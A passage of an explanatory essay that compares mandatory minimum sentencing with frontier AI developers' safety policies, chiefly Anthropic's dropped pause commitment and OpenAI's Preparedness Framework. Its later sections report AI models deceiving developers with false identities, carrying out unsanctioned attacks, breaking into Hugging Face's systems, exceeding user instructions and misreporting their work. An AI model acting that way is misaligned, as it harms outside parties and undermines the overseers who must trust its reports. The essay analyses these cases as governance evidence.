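After *Offen*, the sentence depended largely on a judge's assessment of risk, which the automatic rule had been meant to replace. Parliament repealed the provision in 2003 and introduced new sentences for dangerous offenders.

Legislators can also narrow an exception. When South Africa's Parliament made its minimums permanent in 2007, it listed facts that judges could no longer count in a rapist's favor, such as the victim's sexual history or lack of visible injuries. In 2022 the British Parliament narrowed the exception to several minimums, including three years for a third home burglary. Judges had been able to give a lower sentence whenever the minimum would be unjust in the circumstances, but after the change they could do so only in "exceptional circumstances."

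The federal safety valve leaves much less to interpretation, because Congress wrote it as a checklist. Judges have little room to stretch a limit on criminal-history points, whereas they can read a phrase such as "substantial and compelling" to fit a case nobody foresaw. The checklist therefore protects the minimum better, but it also leaves more people serving sentences that the judge considers unjust.

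### Whether long minimums deter

A minimum that judges and prosecutors partly avoid might still be worth having if it prevents crime. California's crime rate fell by 43 percent in the five years after 1994, but it had already fallen by 10 percent in the three years before. Brown and Jolivette compared the four large counties that used the three-strikes law most with the four that used it least. From 1994 to 2003, crime fell by an average of 37 percent in the first group and 33 percent in the second. Violent crime fell by 44 percent and 45 percent respectively. If the law had caused most of the decline, crime should have fallen much more in the counties that used it heavily. Eight counties are too few to rule out a modest effect.

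Helland and Tabarrok (2007) found a deterrent effect in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*. They compared people who had two strikes with people who had also stood trial twice for crimes that count as strikes, but were convicted of a lesser crime at one of those trials. The two groups had faced similar charges, but only the first risked 25 years to life for another felony, and it had 17 to 20 percent fewer felony arrests after release. Trial outcomes are not purely random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but Helland and Tabarrok found no similar gap in states without a three-strikes law.

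This result is compatible with the county figures. Brown and Jolivette cite research estimating that people with strikes commit about 11 percent of California's felonies. Even if people with two strikes committed all of these, deterring a fifth of those crimes would reduce felonies by only about 2 percent (0.11 × 0.20), too little for a comparison of counties to detect. Helland and Tabarrok estimated that the extra imprisonment cost about $148,000 per crime deterred, and thought the money would prevent more crime if the state spent it on police.

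Kessler and Levitt (1999) studied the five-year sentence addition for repeat serious felonies that California voters approved in 1982. Anyone who received it would have been in prison for the first few years anyway, so longer imprisonment could not explain an immediate fall in crime. Crimes covered by the measure fell by 4 percent relative to other crimes in the first year and by 8 percent within three years. But Kessler and Levitt used figures for odd-numbered years only. Webster, Doob and Zimring (2006) added the missing years and found that the decline had begun before the vote, which leaves little reason to attribute it to the measure.

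Results for minimum sentences for gun offences are also mixed. The National Institute of Justice's 1997 review lists a short-term deterrent effect in Massachusetts, none in Michigan or Florida, and a fall in homicide but not in other violent crime across six cities. Doob and Webster (2003) concluded from a wider review that harsher sentences do not reduce crime through deterrence. Nagin (2013) was more cautious, but found little evidence that making long sentences longer deters enough to justify the cost, and better evidence that a higher chance of being caught does.

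Helland and Tabarrok's study is the best evidence for deterrence here, but it concerns an extreme case. People with two strikes faced an increase from a few years in prison to a possible life term, and they had good reason to know about it. Most mandatory minimums increase sentences by less, and the people they affect are less likely to have heard of them.

### Expiring penalties or permanent reforms

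Michael Tonry would prefer legislatures to repeal mandatory minimums, but he has also proposed ways to limit the harm if they will not. His main proposal is to make the penalties presumptive, so that a judge would start from the stated sentence but could depart from it by giving written reasons, which a higher court could review. He would also confine any remaining mandatory laws to a few especially serious crimes and give them sunset clauses of three to five years.

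Several American states have used presumptive guidelines, and the National Institute of Justice reported that their judges usually followed them. In 1991 the U.S. Sentencing Commission also preferred guidelines to mandatory minimums, partly because guidelines take more account of differences between offenders. *Romero* moved California some way toward this model, since judges there must record their reasons for disregarding a strike. South Africa's experience makes Tonry's sunset clauses look weaker. They might work better if the law required an independent evaluation before each renewal, although legislators could still ignore the evaluation.

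Ehrett, in *Public Choice and the Mandatory Minimum Temptation* (2017), proposes that reformers ask voters to ban mandatory minimums in state constitutions, which would make repeal permanent, rather than make severe laws expire. Ehrett argues that legislators want above all to be re-elected and cannot risk looking soft on crime after a shocking case. In 2016 a California judge gave Brock Turner, a Stanford student convicted of sexual assault, a sentence that many people considered far too short. Legislators who were otherwise skeptical of mandatory minimums soon passed a new one for sexual assault. Ehrett expects such laws to fall mostly on poorer and non-white defendants rather than on defendants like Turner.

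A constitutional ban would prevent the legislature from responding this way, and no single legislator would have to take the blame for leniency. One objection is that the voters who would have to pass the ban are the same people whose anger frightens legislators. Ehrett replies that voters' considered views differ from their reactions to a notorious case, and that a long campaign gives them time to reflect. But Ehrett concedes that a scandal just before the election could lead voters to reject the measure, and that a defeat might encourage supporters of minimums.

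California's 2012 vote supports Ehrett's view of voters, but its 1994 vote counts against it. Thirteen months after the first signatures for Proposition 184, voters were still angry enough to pass it, even though the legislature had already enacted the same law. A ban would also last only as long as people supported it. Californians can amend their constitution by a simple majority vote, and they reversed parts of Proposition 47 after only ten years.

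## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

The board of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, can change the company's main safety policy on its own, whereas California's legislators cannot easily soften the three-strikes law. Anthropic adopted this Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other frontier developer had published a similar one, and promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, having never had to act on it.

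### The policy of 2023

The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with stricter safeguards than the last against misuse of a model and theft of its weights. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. If one of them reached a capability threshold, for example by becoming able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to apply ASL-3. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

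Anthropic described ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It could not yet tell what such capable models would require, so it was promising to meet standards it had not written. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had expected some of the higher safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company to put in place alone, and had hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time it needed those safeguards.

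Anthropic wrote the rule, tested its own models against it and had the power to change it. The 2023 version of the policy had a narrow emergency clause that let the company loosen its restrictions if, for example, a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. The company also promised to update the policy regularly. Under the present text, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who have no veto.

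### Looser terms in 2024 and 2025

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and reported four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late and changed one test without updating the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. In one field, the tests were not designed to show the sixfold safety margin the policy called for between a tested model and a threshold.

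Anthropic judged that none of this had put anyone at much risk, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. In two of the four cases it relaxed the rule it had failed to meet. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had crowded out more thorough testing. It also replaced the fixed margin with an informal estimate, because nobody could yet predict capabilities well enough to measure the margin.

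Version 2.0 also moved the policy from a rule toward a standard. Staff now had to make a convincing case that a model was still well below each threshold, instead of running preset tests. This was stricter in one respect, because doubt counted against the company, but it left more to the staff's judgment. Anthropic also put a much broader competitor clause in a footnote. If a rival had passed one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and press the US government to regulate.

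The table summarizes the log of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | AI Safety Levels and the duty to pause |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Reasoned cases in place of preset tests; a new threshold for AI research ability |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | More thresholds; no more duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
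| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | No duty to pause; roadmap and risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer research threshold; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Trustees may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
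| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revised research threshold; fewer employees guaranteed the full risk report |

Version 2.2 changed the security standard in the same month that Anthropic first applied ASL-3. Until then, the only insiders the standard did not require Anthropic to guard against were those recruited or coerced by a highly sophisticated state. The amendment extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model's weights, and that amateurs seeking a weapon were more likely to get help by tricking a public model than by stealing one. That may well be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just as it was about to be held to it, and outsiders had little means of telling whether it did so because its analysis had improved or because the new standard was easier to meet.

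### ASL-3 and the biology tests

The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025 mainly addressed the risk that a model could help people with modest resources and training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic added classifiers to block dangerous exchanges. These are separate AI systems that screen users' questions and the model's answers. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and limited how much data could leave its systems to make the model's weights harder to copy.

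Yet Anthropic had not found that its models had crossed the biology threshold. They passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. It couldn't show that the risk was high either, because passing a test of biological knowledge does not show that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and by the time such a trial ends, the developer has more powerful models than the ones tested.

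Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the writing of version 3.0, said that the company still lacked compelling evidence of high risk nine months after it activated ASL-3. He concluded that it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would cross early enough for companies to act safely, but late enough for the danger to persuade governments.

Drug weight, which triggers many mandatory minimum sentences, is easy to measure but a poor proxy for how serious a crime is. Anthropic chose a trigger for pausing that was much closer to the harm it cared about, but then could not measure whether that trigger had been reached.

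When it was unsure whether ASL-3 applied, the company chose caution. Invented numbers show why it might not do the same at a higher level. Suppose the evidence leaves a 40 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and that releasing such a model without more safeguards would cause harm of 20. Adding the safeguards then prevents an expected harm of 8 (0.4 × 20). If adding them means a loss of 2 for the company, a company that cares about the harm will do so without waiting for proof. If it can comply only through a long pause that means a loss of 15, it has a reason to demand better evidence or to change the rule. A higher threshold usually concerns a greater harm, and at a harm of 50 even the pause would be worthwhile, because it would prevent an expected harm of 20 (0.4 × 50). But the company might still not pause, because it would bear the whole loss from pausing while most of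 the harm would fall on other people.

Anthropic faced the same uncertainty about whether its models could automate AI research. Version 2.2 set a threshold, called AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain how it had dealt with the danger that the model might pursue harmful goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished the threshold.

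### What the policy changed while it lasted

The biology safeguards are the best evidence that the policy affected what Anthropic did. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks in this field without a very similar policy. Researchers worked on the classifiers largely because the policy required results. Other teams had to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and make sure partners offering the models used them too. The written requirement gave these people a common priority when many of them had other priorities.

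Anthropic also wrote a long account of its ASL-3 safeguards for its board and the public. Afterward, according to Karnofsky, staff who wanted to weaken a safeguard often remarked that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky was less sure that the results justified so much effort. He thought the policy's effect on security was mixed, because it concentrated work on a few measures that may not have been the best use of that effort.

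These are an insider's judgments, and nobody can compare Anthropic with a version of itself that had no policy. Some rivals introduced similar classifiers, so Anthropic might eventually have done so without the policy. Anthropic also credits the policy with influencing its rivals, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have done so since 2023.

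None of this required a pause. The duty to pause may have helped by making it expensive for Anthropic to fail to put safeguards in place, but at ASL-3 the company could meet its own requirements at reasonable cost.

### The incentive not to find a threshold crossed

By early 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would cross the next thresholds within two years. Staff generally took the policy to mean that the company would then have to protect its weights against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or putting security so far ahead of other work that the effect would be much the same.

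A finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would therefore have meant that the company should more or less stop. Karnofsky wrote that the requirements were harming Anthropic's assessment of risk. If the company had kept them, its staff would constantly have needed to argue either that the models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards were good enough. Karnofsky expected it to be easier to write honestly about risk once the conclusion no longer had such serious consequences. Williams and Freund describe the same incentive and note that it could have misled the public.

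The account is evidence that staff were under pressure, which is weaker than evidence that anyone misjudged a model. But similar pressure led English juries to undervalue stolen goods so that thieves would not hang. The jurors had nothing to gain from the verdict, whereas Anthropic's staff worked for the company that would have to pause. Removing the requirement to pause makes it easier for staff to judge a model honestly, but their judgment then has less effect.

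### Three reasons for version 3.0

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy. Its test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else that the danger was real. Politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and the federal government had made little progress on AI safety. The policy's higher levels would require safeguards that no company could put in place alone.

The company could have kept treating ambiguous results as a reason for caution, as it did with biology, so such results do not by themselves count against a duty to pause. But they undermined the thresholds' other purpose, which was to produce evidence that would move governments and rivals to act together. The political climate made joint action even less likely. Williams and Freund reply that if the problem is one of collective action, the company should, by its own logic, have pressed harder for regulation.

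The third reason is the strongest, although Anthropic's illustration overstates it. Anthropic cited a RAND report that grades the security of model weights from level 1 to level 5 and describes level 5 as "currently not possible." But Anthropic's former ASL-4 security standard, which it now recommends to the whole industry for models that can greatly accelerate research, corresponds roughly to level 4. Karnofsky claimed that the company could not reach even the security needed against state-backed programs quickly enough without stopping or nearly stopping. Outsiders can't easily check how long reaching that security would take or how much work the company would have to stop.

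Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It could have waited until it did, or made the higher levels easy to satisfy, but it thought the second option would go against the spirit of the policy. Karnofsky considered the change urgent because the old requirements were already distorting the company's plans.

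### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company kept its ASL-3 safeguards as a unilateral commitment. The more demanding measures became recommendations, which it said it would promote but "cannot commit to following" alone. In place of the pause, it offered a roadmap, risk reports, outside review in some cases and promises that depend on what competitors do.

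The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic does not regard as hard commitments, though it grades its progress openly and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. In February 2026, the company set a goal of developing, by January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside testers in its reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met this goal on October 6, after comparing the two on its biological weapons classifiers. The goal was demanding and its result measurable, although the company made the comparison itself. Another early goal was only to launch some ambitious security projects, which it had done by April. Meeting goals chosen because they are achievable can show that a company is working steadily, but not that it is doing enough to address the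 danger.

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its released models and certain models it uses only internally. It must estimate the danger that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out a chain of claims about whether its models might secretly work against people, starting with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It also includes Claude's review of the argument. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trustees must approve it too.

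The policy requires an outside review whenever the trustees ask for one. Otherwise, it requires one only if the report both covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and has had so much removed from its public version that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic has invited reviews before the policy required them. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed or cut their review, but removed nothing. Reviewers have more freedom when the policy requires the review, because they may then publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information.

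An appendix keeps a duty to delay in some circumstances, as the current version sets out:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
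| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, though it says it would strongly consider doing so. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals had weaker ones, and now starts with weaker safeguards that it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

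### The dispute over whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics of version 3.0 were angrier about the loss of the promise to pause than about any particular safeguard. One recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees described the policy as tying the company to the mast and invited the critic to hold the company to its word. Another argued that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to drop the promise, and that some had made career decisions because of it.

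Karnofsky replied that a new kind of policy was always likely to change drastically, and that a voluntary pause had never been one of its main goals. The policy was meant to get companies to work harder on safeguards, try out practices that lawmakers could later require, and build agreement about the risks. Karnofsky's earlier writing had allowed for competitor clauses, and the critic who recalled the conversations accepted that Karnofsky personally had been consistent. Another defender said the policy had always depended on leading to regulation, which now looked very unlikely. But Karnofsky wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a commitment to act alone, and asked for specific accounts of who had promised what.

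The company's wording supports the critics. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last before the rewrite, begins by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Readers had to find the footnote about competitors to learn how conditional this commitment was. Williams and Freund think the company gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct it.

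A deeper objection is that the promise was never a commitment. Critics say that if Anthropic's leaders could change the policy whenever they thought a pause was a bad idea, it only ever required a pause when they thought one was a good idea. In Schelling's terms this was a vow, with no one entitled to enforce it. The objection is right about the form of the policy, but breaking a promise may still have consequences for a maker who is free to amend it. Anthropic had to announce the change, defend it publicly and accept some loss of trust. It evidently expected these consequences to be less serious than those of keeping the promise.

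Going by the published text, Anthropic did not break its policy, because the policy allowed amendments. People who relied on the company's description of the policy as a public commitment still had good reason to feel misled. Anthropic also did not use the competitor clause, which would have required it to identify a rival that had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It changed the rule before any such case arose.

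Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind when it had to pause, or kept it and used the competitor clause, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit that it would not have kept the promise. They worry that other developers will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They found the loss tolerable partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, so at least some informed outsiders already gave the promise little weight.

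### The first threshold under the new policy

The thresholds remained hard to judge after February 2026. Version 3.0 set the threshold for research automation at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It was unclear whether this meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate of progress itself, and version 3.1 specified the rate of progress. If models would normally improve ninefold in a year, counting gains from both computing power and better methods, then doubling the rate of progress means they improve 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

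Version 3.4 revised the threshold again. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate but AI restores it to that rate, the threshold is not met, even though AI accounts for half the progress. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." A model also meets the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

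Within months, the company was close to the threshold. The public Risk Report of August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, 1.5 percent below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not.

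METR had far more access than an ordinary reader, but could not share much of what it saw. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. The public can therefore learn from the assessment that informed people disagreed slightly about the threshold, but cannot use it to judge who was right.

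On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met, in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing. Readers of a prospectus can sue over false statements in it, which readers of the safety policy generally cannot do. The company based the finding on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible, and that relying on forecasts makes sense when measurements arrive after the research they describe. But the company did not disclose which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

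Under the policy, Anthropic now plans to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious conduct by people or models. It also plans more ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' behavior. It is less clear whether outside review has become compulsory even without a request from the trustees. That duty depends on a particular model crossing the threshold, but Anthropic based its finding on the overall pace of progress. It said it was still evaluating the implications.

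The old policy would have required much more. Its highest research threshold was similar, and staff understood it to require protection against state-backed thieves, with a pause if the company could not provide it. But Anthropic might not have reached the same finding if that had obliged it to pause. It may have declared the threshold met partly because doing so now required much less of it. Karnofsky expected the new policy to make the company more honest in this way.

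Twenty days later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, which means getting a model to act in line with human values and intentions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that also proposes legislation, Amodei (2026) called a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The postponement shows that the company will delay training for safety at its own discretion, but it is short compared with the pause, perhaps of years, that Karnofsky thought the old thresholds might have required.

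## The safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but OpenAI kept a written duty to stop developing a model if it became dangerous enough. That duty is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that a new version was coming.

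### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI ability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each.

| Ability | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
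| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

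Before OpenAI releases a model at the High threshold, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical threshold, it also needs safeguards during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified them. Like Anthropic, OpenAI promised to meet standards it had not yet written. It expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

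These triggers are closer to standards than they look. Preset scores on automated tests suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold, but the finding rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The framework also gives examples of safeguards without saying how well they must work. For that reason, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment." The first version had a blunter limit. OpenAI could release only models that it rated medium risk or lower, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

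A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, appoints the group's members for one-year terms. That person also makes the decision and may do so without the group. A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. It is unclear who does the work below this level. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, though OpenAI disputes the report.

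### The competitor clause

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

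Anthropic's 2024 clause was looser than OpenAI's, since it also covered a rival that was only about to cross a threshold. OpenAI's conditions make it harder to exaggerate what a rival is doing, since the rival can respond to a public announcement. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions, and it may know little about another company's safeguards.

The conditions also allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a careless rival at 40. OpenAI could drop to 41 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because once criminals have access to the rival's model, a second one may add little danger. If every developer had the same clause, they could all end up with safeguards only slightly better than those of the least careful developer.

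The same result can also come about less visibly. When the advisory group considers whether safeguards are sufficient, the framework requires it to take account of the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival is careless, OpenAI's safeguards can therefore look adequate without OpenAI invoking the clause. OpenAI would then have no duty to announce a change, because that duty applies only when it invokes the clause.

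### Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. Its triggers, called Critical Capability Levels, cover the automation of AI research and the misuse of models for biological and other mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and, since September 2025, large-scale manipulation. The company runs tests designed to give early warning that a model is approaching a level. If a model reaches one, it cannot go into general release until Google's internal review bodies accept a written case that the risk is manageable.

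Google's triggers resemble OpenAI's, but similarly worded triggers can differ greatly. Google reaches one of its levels for AI research when progress is substantially faster than in 2020 to 2024, for example twice as fast. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires progress five times as fast, so a step between models that took 20 weeks in 2024 would have to take four. If AI made research three times as fast at both companies, Google would have reached its level, but OpenAI would not have reached Critical unless its model also outperformed human scientists.

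Google's framework gives the company more room to depart from its commitments than OpenAI's does. In the February 2025 version, Google described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols. It did not commit to confirming a rival's conduct first, announcing a change or keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

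OpenAI and Google had both made stricter promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where they, Anthropic and 13 other companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

| | Trigger | Promise | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Risks the company would consider intolerable unless it reduced them | In the extreme, not to develop or deploy the model at all | None based on rivals' conduct |
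| OpenAI, 2025 | High and Critical thresholds | Safeguards before release; at Critical, a halt until it has specified safeguards | Lower safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them, on conditions |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Critical Capability Levels | An approved safety case before general release | Adoption may depend on what other developers do |

The two companies could deny that their frameworks took back part of what they had promised in Seoul. They could argue that the commitments let each company set its own thresholds, and that what counts as an intolerable risk depends partly on the risks already in the world. The text is consistent with that reading, but under it the strictest of the three promises has the least definite trigger.

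### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

OpenAI's duty to halt came into question in the summer of 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. In August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before this point but was still rewriting it.

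On September 1, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. By then the company had set stricter requirements for training. It had continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, held back some larger runs for longer, and restarted its large training run on August 28.

OpenAI took the threshold seriously enough to delay expensive work, but it did not stop all development. Whether the framework required it to stop depends on when Astra crossed the threshold and when OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI determined both dates. It made the formal finding four days after restarting the run, so it never had to declare a model Critical while it lacked safeguards that it considered adequate. The evidence may simply have arrived in that order, but a company that wanted to avoid a halt would have chosen the same order.

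### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release the new version, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. It also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorized scope and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

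The framework's High and Critical thresholds cannot have determined this, because they are based on what a model can do, and GPT-6.1's failings were in how it behaved. The framework does address misaligned behavior, but through a standard that someone has to interpret. One way for OpenAI to show that a capable model is safe is to find "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming, which requires a judgment about what is sufficient.

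OpenAI may have had a stricter internal rule. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use," so a failed test could already stop a model at an earlier stage. But Jain explained the decision by comparison with the previous model, which suggests that managers did not simply apply a fixed score. They most likely used their judgment, with test results as evidence and perhaps an internal benchmark as a guide.

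When a new model is judged against the last one, the strictness of the standard depends on how safe the last one was. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) points to a report by Britain's AI Security Institute, published the same day, on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models and invented false identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to suspect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

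The decision still did OpenAI some harm. It came a day before the company's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. No law or published threshold appears to have forced it. This is good evidence that people with discretion sometimes hold back even when doing so harms their company, and any argument for binding them has to account for that. How often they hold back is harder to judge, because the public hears about models that companies shelve but seldom about those released despite doubts.

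OpenAI was also under unusual pressure to be careful. Its models had attacked outside organizations several times that year, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so another incident could have been very expensive. Its loss was also limited, because it planned to build later versions on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks it is negligent to leave such choices to any private company, because the next company may face stronger temptations or have worse managers.

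OpenAI has since begun to turn some of its judgments into rules. On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It was working on a framework to codify this requirement.

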